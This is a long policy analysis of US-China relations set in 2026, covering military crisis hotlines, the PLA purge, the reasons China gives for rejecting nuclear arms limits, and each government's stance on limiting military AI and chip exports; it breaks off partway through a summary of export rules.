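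American ships and aircraft patrol close to China, while Chinese forces seldom patrol close to the continental United States. Many Chinese analysts therefore attribute the risk of an accident to the American presence and think the way to reduce it is for the Americans to move away. In Singapore in 2023, Li Shangfu bluntly told foreign navies and air forces to mind their own business. Another version of the argument is that crisis channels may encourage the United States to take more risks, as a seat belt may encourage a speeding driver to go faster.

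Economists call this moral hazard, and the logic is sound but incomplete. In an invented example, American aircraft make 1,000 flights a year near China, one flight in 10,000 ends in a collision, and half of all collisions turn into a serious crisis, so a crisis occurs about every 20 years. A channel that halved the chance of a collision becoming a crisis would lengthen the interval to 40 years. But if Washington felt safe enough to double its flights, the interval would return to 20 years, and China would have to put up with twice as many spy flights.

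China might also want some of the risk to remain. Schelling wrote about threats that "leave something to chance", in which a government deters its rival by letting a situation become dangerous for both. A Chinese planner who cannot stop American patrols by force might hope that fear of an accident will make the US send fewer patrols and keep them further away, but a reliable hotline would weaken that fear.

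The available numbers do not support the claim about American behaviour. The South China Sea Probing Initiative, a Beijing research group that tracks US forces, counted roughly 1,000 American reconnaissance flights over that sea in 2022 and about the same in 2023. China had shut most of the channels for much of that time. If the channels had been encouraging the flights, the count should have dropped noticeably. Public tracking data miss some aircraft, and the Pentagon plans many patrols long in advance, so a small effect might not show up in the counts, but a large effect seems unlikely.

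China's defence of suspending talks as a political signal is harder to dismiss. Suspension injures nobody and is easy to reverse. It is also a believable sign of anger because it puts China's own forces in greater danger. Washington has used the same signal, suspending military contacts after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld also cut them back after the EP-3 collision.

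One American reply is that cancelling talks has not replaced more dangerous signals. In August 2022, China cancelled the talks and also fired ballistic missiles into the waters around Taiwan. Another reply is that repeated use has weakened the signal. The official who listed Beijing's excuses in 2024 clearly no longer treated each one as news.

The better reply is that the argument for signalling covers visits and conferences but not emergency calls. China can show displeasure by cancelling a visit. Refusing to say whether a ship is about to open fire adds little to that message and makes the situation much more dangerous. China came close to drawing this distinction in November 2024, when it cancelled the ministers' meeting but kept the maritime one, though it has never promised to observe it.

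Chinese opinion also varies. Song Zhongping, a military commentator, argued in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that better hotlines between the two militaries would help keep the peace in the region. He also wanted the militaries to refine their rules regularly, because an unintended incident could have wider consequences. Xi called for "crisis communication and prevention mechanisms" at his meeting with Trump and Putin in Shenzhen, though it is easier to favour hotlines while relations are good.

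### The position in late 2026

The channels were busy again by the middle of 2026. Robson (2026) reported that Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, said in July that communication between the two militaries was "stronger than it has been in years". Smith credited Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with repairing a broken channel. This gave Hegseth too much credit, since most of the links had reopened under Biden. Hegseth himself had implied that the channels were new. After meeting Dong in Malaysia in the autumn of 2025, he announced that the two had agreed to "set up military-to-military channels", in a post quoted by Fox News.

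At the same event as Smith, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, welcomed the improvement but listed four red lines that Washington should not challenge, including Taiwan, China's political system and its right to development. A dispute over any of them could lead to another suspension.

In September the two governments promised to speed up work on crisis communications, and the two militaries were to sign the planned memorandum "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The militaries do not appear to have signed it by early December.

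The crisis working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, a civilian who handles China policy at the Pentagon, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy head of a bureau in the PLA's office for foreign military relations, led the Chinese. They discussed "additional channels" and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). These are sensible topics, but it is a little discouraging that officials still had to discuss them 18 years after the telephone link opened. The Pentagon calls the meetings annual, but by the Chinese count this was only the fourth in six years.

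US and Chinese maritime officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. The officers reviewed how the two forces had applied the Rules of Behavior during the year and settled the agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). They had also met in Hawaii in May. The Chinese defence ministry called the Shanghai talks "candid, practical and constructive" but did not say how many unsafe encounters the officers had discussed. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews change anything.

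Hegseth accompanied Trump to Beijing in May, but a separate visit for military talks remained a plan. The Pentagon intended to send Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, later that month to prepare for it, according to The Star's *Will US defence strategy architect Colby pave the way for Hegseth’s China* (2026). On 6 November Stephen Orlins, president of the National Committee on US-China Relations, told a conference in Hainan that Hegseth and Paparo might soon go. Paparo's visit would be the first by an American commander in the Pacific since 2015, according to Sputnik's *媒体：美防长与印太司令或很快访华* (2026).

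When a reporter asked about the plan a week later, Chinese defence spokesman Chen Xi said only that the two defence establishments were coordinating "dialogues at different levels", according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that the visit had taken place. Dong was abroad during the Shenzhen summit, meeting the British defence secretary in Britain on 19 November, according to China Military Online's *Chinese Defense Minister holds talks with British Counterpart* (2026).

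### Who would answer a call?

A Chinese defence minister who takes a call may not be able to do much about a crisis. The minister mainly conducts military diplomacy, and Robertson described the post as largely ceremonial, whereas the US defence secretary stands directly below the president in the chain of command. The Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands the PLA, and Dong did not get a seat on it when he became minister in December 2023. In 2021, Austin's staff tried to arrange a call with one of the commission's vice-chairmen instead of the minister, but China would not agree.

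Xi's purge of the PLA has made it even harder to know whom to call. Beijing Bulletin's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026) reports suspended death sentences for Wei Fenghe, the minister Austin tried to reach about the balloon, and Li Shangfu, who shook Austin's hand in Singapore. China replaced Fang Fenghui within weeks of his agreement with Dunford and later jailed him for life. General Liu Zhenli, who represented the PLA in the call that reopened contacts in December 2023, came under investigation in January 2026. By the end of that month, only Xi and one general remained untouched among the seven men who had joined the commission in 2022.

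An American commander could therefore spend years getting to know a counterpart who then disappears. PLA officers already needed political approval before they could say much to a foreigner, and those who have seen their superiors removed are unlikely to improvise on the telephone. In a fast crisis, they may not answer until they have instructions. If they do answer, they may give only the official line when the American side wants to know what a particular ship is doing.

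New commanders can rebuild contacts. General Yang Zhibin, who runs the Eastern Theatre Command opposite Taiwan, led the Chinese delegation to a conference of defence chiefs in Canada in 2026 and met American representatives there, according to Global Times. The party had expelled his predecessor the year before. The working-level meetings have also continued through the purge, perhaps because the colonels who attend them have little power to lose.

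The purge may matter less than it seems if Xi was always going to make the important decisions himself. Trump could then try to call him directly, and after several meetings in one year Xi might well answer. But neither president would know firsthand what had happened at sea. Each would depend on reports from his own officers, and Xi's would be new to their posts and afraid to give him bad news.

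## Why does China reject nuclear arms limits?

China has agreed to several hotlines and rules of conduct with the United States, but it has never accepted a limit on how many nuclear weapons it may own. It most often justifies this by saying that it has far fewer than the United States or Russia. The disparity is real, but it cannot fully explain China's refusal, because some limits would let China catch up.

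### How many warheads each side has

China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal. The most widely used estimates come from a team at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group in Washington. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, give these figures for 2026:

| | Russia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warheads, including retired ones | 5,420 | 5,042 | 620 |
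| Warheads in the military stockpile | 4,400 | 3,700 | 620 |
| Warheads on missiles or at air bases | 1,796 | 1,770 | 34 |

Excluding retired warheads, the United States has about six warheads for every Chinese one, and Russia has about seven. China keeps nearly all of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles that would carry them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also put the Chinese total at 620 (Choi, *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*, 2026). This matches the FAS estimate, but the two are not fully independent because the FAS team contributes to the institute's yearbook.

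According to *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025), the Pentagon's latest report on China's armed forces called their recent buildup "historic". The Pentagon put China's nuclear stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and said growth had slowed, but it still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would require adding roughly 95 a year.

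In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) call that pace potentially feasible. China probably has enough plutonium and highly enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, though it would need to produce more to go far beyond that. But the Pentagon seems to have simply extended the growth rate from 2019 to 2023, and American agencies have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, yet in 2020 the Pentagon still put the number in the low 200s.

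### A ceiling, a freeze and a proportional cut

"Limits" can mean very different things for a country with 620 warheads. This table applies three simple formulas to the military stockpiles.

| Formula | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (2026) | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Common ceiling of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| Freeze | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Everyone cuts by half | 1,850 | 2,200 | 310 |

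Under a common ceiling of 1,000, the United States would scrap 2,700 warheads while China could add 380, about as many as the Pentagon expects it to add anyway. Washington has little reason to offer this, since it would then face two rivals with as many warheads as it had. A ceiling of 4,400 would require no country to scrap warheads and would let China expand its arsenal to seven times its current size. But if the ceiling came with inspections, China would have to reveal where its weapons are.

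A freeze would be the worst of the three for China's standing, because it would make the six-to-one ratio permanent.

A proportional cut would do the most damage to China's ability to retaliate, even though it sounds fairer. Suppose that an American surprise attack destroyed nine in ten Chinese warheads and that missile defences then stopped 25 of those that China fired back. (Both numbers are invented.) With 620 warheads, China would have 62 left and 37 would get through. With 310, it would have 31 left and only six would get through. Halving the arsenal would therefore reduce the retaliation by more than four-fifths. The United States would also have half as many warheads, but still six for each Chinese one.

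Trump said the Chinese had offered him a bargain in which they would stop building nuclear weapons and the United States would give up 2,000. This would be much better for Beijing, because the American stockpile would fall to about 1,700, less than three times the size of China's.

### Disparity and secrecy

Trump said on 15 October 2026 that he was holding talks with Moscow and Beijing on denuclearisation. The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China's nuclear force was in no way comparable with those of the United States and Russia. According to the Chinese news portal ifeng, she called it unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join disarmament talks "at this stage". She said countries with huge arsenals have a special responsibility to disarm first.

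American officials can answer that the United States has already cut its stockpile by nearly 90 per cent from its 1967 peak. China did not accept a limit in response to those cuts, and it has not said how far the American and Russian arsenals would have to shrink before it would accept one. The United States therefore cannot know whether any cut it could safely make would be enough.

Secrecy is a better reason to refuse limits, though Chinese officials mention it less. A small force is safer if an enemy can't find it. Kristensen and colleagues argue that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some of the missiles it has dispersed in mountain tunnels.

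Inspections could make China's nuclear forces more vulnerable by revealing which of its new silos, the underground tubes used to launch missiles, are loaded. Satellite images show about 320 silos in three desert fields, but the Pentagon believes that only a little more than 100 hold missiles. An attacker who did not know which ones were loaded would have to target all 320, but an inspector's report could cut that number by two-thirds. The United States and Russia could risk letting inspectors count each other's missiles because both had large forces, including submarines that inspectors could not follow to sea.

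Secrecy also has a drawback for China, because it frightens the United States. The Chinese government has barely acknowledged building the silo fields, so American planners have to guess how many silos it will fill with missiles, and cautious planners guess high. High estimates can justify new American weapons, which then give China a reason to build and hide more of its own.

### Missile defence and precision strike

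A limit on warheads would also not restrict two American capabilities that worry China. One is defence against long-range missiles. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, meant mainly to stop a North Korean attack, and they could not stop a large Chinese one. In January 2025, Trump ordered a much bigger system, later named Golden Dome, to protect the country from Russia and China as well. Nobody knows how well it will work. If it does work well, a permanent cap would keep China from overwhelming it in the simplest way, by building more missiles.

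The other is a precise conventional strike, which an American president might order more readily than a nuclear one. China seems to take this threat seriously. According to Kristensen and colleagues, its new silo fields lie deeper inland than nearly all its other intercontinental missile bases and beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles.

Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, finds support for a similar reading in Chinese sources. He argues that since the 1960s the size of the force has depended on which country Chinese leaders saw as the main adversary. They came to regard the force they had built against the Soviet Union in the 1980s as sufficient. On this account, the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 because the main adversary is now the United States, and China is not racing for parity. If Zhang is right, the buildup could stop without a treaty once Chinese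 leaders again consider their force sufficient, though American decisions about missile defence would affect how large a force they think they need.

### No first use

China would rather limit when countries may use nuclear weapons than how many they may own. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, it has promised never to use them first "at any time and under any circumstances". In July 2024 it proposed that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) conclude a treaty promising not to use nuclear weapons first against one another.

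A no-first-use treaty would require little of China, because it would only repeat existing Chinese policy. The United States would give up much more. It has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and other allies, and has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first to do so. If those allies stopped believing in American protection, some might build their own nuclear weapons, which Beijing would not want either.

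American officials also doubt that China would keep its promise not to use nuclear weapons first in a desperate war, and inspectors cannot verify in advance whether it would. The Pentagon judged in 2024 that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's survival. Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces.

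The promise still has some substance, however. A country that stores its warheads apart from its missiles cannot easily launch a surprise nuclear attack, and Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that China has abandoned the policy. More troubling, the Pentagon thinks China is moving toward launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. In a 2021 exercise, a Chinese missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. It is unclear from the Chinese account whether the unit had a nuclear role.

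Launching on warning is consistent with no first use if the warning is correct. If the warning is false, China would use nuclear weapons first while believing it had kept its pledge. The United States and Russia already run this risk. A mutual no-first-use pledge would be worth more if each side also agreed to store its warheads away from its missiles, but the United States and Russia would have to change their forces far more than China would.

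### The American case about speed

The strongest American argument is that China's arsenal is growing. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said China was expanding its arsenal "at a breathtaking pace" and had more launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States (Schneider 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*). China insists that it "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race" (quoted in The Wire China, *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World*). It also says it keeps only the minimum force it needs, but it has never defined that minimum, so the force could double without breaking the promise.

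Some American claims go too far. Cotton's comparison counts empty silos. Kristensen and colleagues credit China with 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles but think only a little over 300 may have missiles assigned to them. The comparison also leaves out submarines, which carry most of America's deployed strategic warheads. Trump told American commanders in 2025 that China would be equal in nuclear weapons within five years. To match the American stockpile by then, China would need roughly 600 new warheads a year and far more plutonium than it is known to have. Even the Pentagon's old projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035, which its recent reports omit, was less than half the American stockpile.

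China doesn't need parity to make American planning harder, though. The United States wants to deter Russia and China at the same time, and a Chinese force of 1,000 warheads would complicate that more than one of 200. This is why Washington wants China in any new treaty and is reluctant to make the deep cuts that China demands first.

### From the 2023 talks to the testing dispute

American and Chinese arms control officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 for their first such talks in years. The American side proposed measures to reduce nuclear risks, and said afterwards that the Chinese side had offered little detail about its own forces. No second meeting followed, and on 17 July 2024 China announced that it had suspended the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

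Taiwan matters enormously to Beijing, but Washington was already selling arms to the island when China agreed to talk. China probably also saw little benefit in continuing. The American agenda emphasised openness about forces, which would have disadvantaged China more than the United States. China was still willing to take small steps of its own choosing. Two months after suspending the talks, it notified the United States, France and some other countries before test-firing an intercontinental missile from Hainan.

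New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, removing a model that Washington might once have offered China. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. China was never a party, so the expiry did not change its legal position. But it made Beijing's main condition, deep American and Russian cuts, harder to meet, because both countries may now legally add warheads. Trump wants a "new, improved and modernized" treaty that includes China, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*.

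In the same month, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, publicly accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing for larger ones. China called the accusation "completely groundless". The network that monitors for tests banned by the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had recorded two small seismic events near China's Lop Nur test site that day, but the organisation that runs it said it could not determine their cause with confidence. The Norwegian monitoring institute NORSAR said the data did not rule out a small natural earthquake.

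American officials put the alleged explosion at 10 tons, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), well below the monitoring organisation's detection threshold of about 500 tons. So the public evidence neither confirms the charge nor clears China. Satellite images show new tunnels, drill rigs and buildings at Lop Nur, which could serve permitted experiments as well as forbidden tests. China and the United States have signed the test ban but not ratified it, and it has not entered into force.

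The dispute at least gave officials something specific to discuss. American and Chinese officials met quietly during 2026 on the sidelines of larger gatherings. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites an October CNN report that they had talked about visiting each other's nuclear sites and that China had raised the idea first. Senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association's magazine that they had not proposed such visits. Guancha, a Shanghai news site, described the contacts as a way to build trust and quite different from disarmament talks. It noted that in March China had shown foreign diplomats a nuclear plant near Chongqing, though the plant had closed long before.

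The public tone was much worse. The five nuclear powers held unannounced talks in New York in the week of 5 October. At a public event on 8 October, US official Christopher Yeaw repeated the charge against China and argued that monitors cannot verify a complete ban on tests. Diplomats who attended called the presentation "confrontational". Washington was asking China to accept more inspection while arguing that inspection could not catch small violations.

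### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin therefore met on 19 November with no draft treaty. Their declaration, which Xinhua published in full, has four points. The first three cover United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The fourth, on nuclear weapons, is two sentences long. It repeats the Reagan-Gorbachev line that nuclear war must never be fought and promises a dialogue on "reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

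The declaration's wording suits China. "Reducing nuclear risks" can mean setting up hotlines or giving advance notice of missile launches, without cutting weapons. "Proliferation" usually refers to the spread of weapons to more countries, so China's own buildup would fall outside that part of the talks unless Washington got it included. The declaration contains no timetable, no named officials and no plan for arms control negotiations. Putin acknowledged that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

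China did move a little. It had consistently refused three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons, but has now agreed to a three-way dialogue on their risks. Officials from all five recognised nuclear powers have discussed their nuclear policies from time to time since 2010, however, so the main change is the presidents' personal backing. Xi did not mention China's condition of deep American and Russian cuts at the summit. This might be another sign of movement, but a weak one, since Mao had restated the substance of that condition only five weeks earlier.

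Trump sounded less hopeful after the meeting than before it. On the flight home, he told Reuters that Xi agreed with him on the concept of limits but that a deal would be very hard to reach, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump*. He said it was difficult for a country with 4,000 weapons to give up half. Before the summit, Fox News had asked him about inspections in all three countries, and he answered, "I think it's fine," but China has not made a similar offer.

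Foreign minister Wang Yi said after the summit that the three countries would keep coordinating at the working level. By early December, none of them appeared to have announced a date, place or delegation for the nuclear dialogue.

### What would have to change

China has not ruled out talks. According to Sputnik, its embassy in Washington said on 15 October that Beijing was open to consultations on arms control if the United States respected China's key interests and created the right conditions. Mao's refusal a day later is compatible with that statement, because consultations need not lead to reductions. China's key interests almost certainly include Taiwan. An American president could delay an arms sale to get talks started, but a 1979 law commits the United States to supplying the island with defensive weapons, so a permanent halt would be much harder.

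For China to accept a limit, either the American and Russian arsenals would have to shrink or China's would have to grow until its leaders felt secure. A better diplomatic atmosphere would not be enough. China's arsenal is already growing, and Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger force could make Chinese leaders less anxious about surviving a first strike. China might therefore be more willing to accept a ceiling if it had 1,000 warheads than if it had 620. But Washington would have to tolerate the buildup in the meantime, and Golden Dome could raise the number of warheads that Beijing thinks it needs.

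This year, France wanted the five powers to discuss a ban on producing more plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The ban would not limit warheads directly, but China would have good reason to see it as another freeze. It would hold China to roughly 1,000 warheads, while the United States has about 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled weapons in storage in Texas.

The bargain most likely to interest Beijing would exchange large American and Russian cuts and some restraint on missile defence for a halt to China's buildup. Russia would have to take part, because Washington would not accept an American stockpile of 1,700 warheads next to a Russian one of 4,400. Any treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, where many members would object to cutting thousands of American warheads in exchange for China stopping at a number it had not yet reached.

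## Why might each government refuse limits on AI?

In nuclear talks, the United States asks for limits and China turns them down. On AI, Trump openly rejects international rules, while Xi repeatedly calls for them. But Xi's government has declined to sign most of the existing texts on military AI, and neither country has offered to slow its own developers.

### What American officials say

On the morning of 24 September, before receiving Xi at the White House, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He claimed that China took the same position and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" He apparently meant that the Department of Justice should prosecute people who misuse AI and that the government should leave developers alone. Two days earlier he had told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology,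 according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, noted that Trump's stance contrasted even with Xi's.

Trump sounded milder in Shenzhen, where he told APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that people must manage carefully, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He added that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". Taken literally, most of this is an objection to rules made by international bodies, which a deal between two presidents would not involve. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account of his meeting with Xi, he also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety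 Coordination* (2026).

American officials' most common reason for refusing limits is their country's lead in AI. Trump argued in September for unfettered development to keep that lead, The Business Times reported. He had called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. After Shenzhen, Bessent called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. His argument has some force, since a company with the strongest model can find holes in its customers' software before an attacker with a weaker model does. But anyone who applied it consistently would reject every limit on American developers for as long as China had capable AI companies.

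Distrust of China is the other common reason. *Don't Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a former Trump administration official who told Politico before the September summit that "there isn't a deal to be had on AI" and perhaps never would be. American sceptics often cite two promises that Xi made in Washington in 2015. He said China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but by 2018 China had put missiles there. He also agreed with President Barack Obama that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking that promise, although private security researchers had seen such thefts fall sharply in between. The decline began before the agreement, so the promise explains only part of it.

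### The Pentagon's plans

It is reasonable to infer from the Pentagon's plans that American officials oppose limits because they want the weapons, though they seldom say so in public. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that he would rather field a system that sometimes misbehaves than field it late. He wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. His seven priority projects include one on drone swarms and another to build software agents that would help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

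China's advantage in numbers explains much of the American interest in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous aircraft and boats within two years, to offset China's larger supply of ships and missiles close to its own coast. These machines also have to work when the enemy jams their radio links. A drone that needs an operator's approval for every shot cannot fire once its link is cut, so a strict rule on human approval would weaken the weapons that the Pentagon hopes will compensate for distance. The looser rule that Bessent described after Shenzhen, about launching major operations, would not weaken them.

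The Pentagon has already fought one limit on its use of AI. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Pentagon officials said they wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose and that a supplier should not restrict that use. A promise between presidents would not raise that objection, because elected officials would have made the decision. But it would still limit the Pentagon, whose officials have shown that they value this freedom.

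### Industry and Congress

Some American AI companies support limits. The day before Xi arrived at the White House, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with a ban that every country could accept, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to check each other's promises. Sam Altman said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. His statement weakens the usual claim that no company can risk slowing down, although a company gives up less in a pause it chooses than in one a treaty imposes. Roytburg observed that well-funded companies could meet the proposed safety requirements most easily, and that others in the industry, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, did not share the two men's view.

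Competition between the companies is also a practical obstacle. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* notes that many private firms drive American AI, whereas a government controlled the bomb. Trump could order the Air Force to keep a promise about drones, but he would need legal powers over companies to keep a promise about how they train their models. His administration has instead spent much of its effort on removing rules, and in December 2025 he signed an order to challenge state laws on AI. It still does some safety work, which it has narrowed to cybersecurity and alignment (making AI do what its makers intend), according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. China would be easiest to engage on these subjects because a failure could harm both countries.

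Nvidia, whose chips train most of the leading AI models, has pushed to sell more chips in China. Its position weakened on 12 November, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. She had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Three committees of the House of Representatives arranged to interview Huang in private on 1 December, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026).

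The Democrats won control of Congress that month and take over in January 2027. Many of them favour stricter rules for AI at home, so limits on American companies may have more support than before. But some members of both parties think Trump has been too soft on chips, which are what China most wants. The House has already passed a Republican bill to extend export controls to computing power rented over the internet. One Senate proposal would let Congress review each licence to sell advanced AI chips to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). If it became law, Trump might be unable to deliver the chip concession that a larger bargain would probably depend on.

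After the election, Trump has more incentive to pursue farm trade than limits on AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that agricultural trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that a deal would help Trump in farming states where his party lost votes. A president can also announce the size of a soybean order, whereas limiting AI mostly draws complaints that he conceded too much.

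### Second place and economic growth

Chinese officials say that others use security as a pretext, and rarely say that they fear being stuck in second place. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above others', according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). Pakistan, a close partner of China, made the point more bluntly at the Security Council in September, warning against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology".

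Whether a limit would hold China back depends on how the limit is set, as with limits on warheads. Ben Cottier and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A freeze at present sizes would leave the Chinese site with one-fourteenth of the American site's capacity indefinitely. A common ceiling at the size of Colossus 2 would let China build a site with fourteen times Horinger's capacity. Beijing could therefore accept some limits on frontier AI without giving up its hope of catching up, but the limits easiest for Washington to accept are those that would preserve the gap.

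China also sees AI largely as a source of growth. Chinese experts tend to regard it as "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon", according to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, an Economist article from May 2026. In 2017 the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2025 it set a target for AI agents and devices to reach more than 90 per cent of their potential users by 2030. The property market is weak and the workforce is shrinking, so few officials would welcome a treaty that slowed these plans.

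Xi may seek a fourth term as leader at the party congress in autumn 2027, and he is very unlikely to sign an agreement before then that accepts permanent American superiority. He has less reason to object to regulation as such. Chinese companies must already register many AI services with the state and follow its content rules, so a Chinese leader could impose a limit on them far more easily than Trump could on American firms. Outsiders would still have to verify that he had imposed it.

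### "Intelligentized" warfare

The PLA expects AI to change how armies fight and calls the result "intelligentized" warfare. In its account, armies first mechanised, then connected their weapons through computer networks, and will now use AI to speed up decisions and direct unmanned forces. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as approaching. Xi's report to the 2022 party congress called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".

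The PLA might resist a limit because of a concept it calls multi-domain precision warfare. Analysts use AI and large amounts of data to find the weak points in an enemy's network of sensors, command posts and supply lines, and commanders then strike those points together. This depends on choosing targets faster than American forces can move or repair them. A rule that a person must examine every target would slow the process, but a rule that a person must order the attack would have little effect.

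The PLA has a second motive, mostly absent in the US military, which is to compensate for weak commanders. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and its own newspapers have complained for years about officers who cannot judge a situation or make a decision under pressure. Xi's purge has since removed many of the experienced commanders. Software that recommends a plan could make up for some of that weakness. But leaders who don't trust their generals are also unlikely to give a machine the authority to start a war. Xi's public statements about human control may well be sincere about decisions at the top of the chain of command, but they are weaker evidence of how much control humans will keep over drones at the bottom.

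### The UN and an organisation of China's own

China prefers to discuss AI in forums where the United States is one voice among many. Xi wants the UN to play a central role, and in July he launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). No major Western democracy joined. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries an AI system for weather warnings.

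WAICO gives China influence without requiring it to give up much. Xinhua's account of its founding mentions no commitment by members to limit military AI or the size of models. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed WAICO and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology. That argument helps China against the United States, but it also makes a private bargain between the two awkward. China has told Pakistan and Indonesia that every nation deserves a seat, so it would have to explain why it had settled the important questions with Trump. China has dealt with this so far by agreeing to bilateral talks about incidents and proposing general rules only at larger meetings.

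### Chip controls and the compute gap

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. China wants the controls loosened, and Roytburg described this as one of Xi's main requests at the September summit. Chinese officials treat the controls as evidence about American motives, asking why Washington is trying to stop China from having AI if it wants help making AI safe. Americans reply that they can cooperate on preventing a disaster without supplying chips to China's military.

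The Commerce Department tightened the rules again on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met. Earlier controls covered chips that a seller shipped to China. A Chinese company could get round them legally by renting time on the same chips in, say, Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, the new rule works in this way:

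- A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H200 scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold.
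- Data centers that already provide this much power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, which takes them to mid-February 2027.
- Sellers also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

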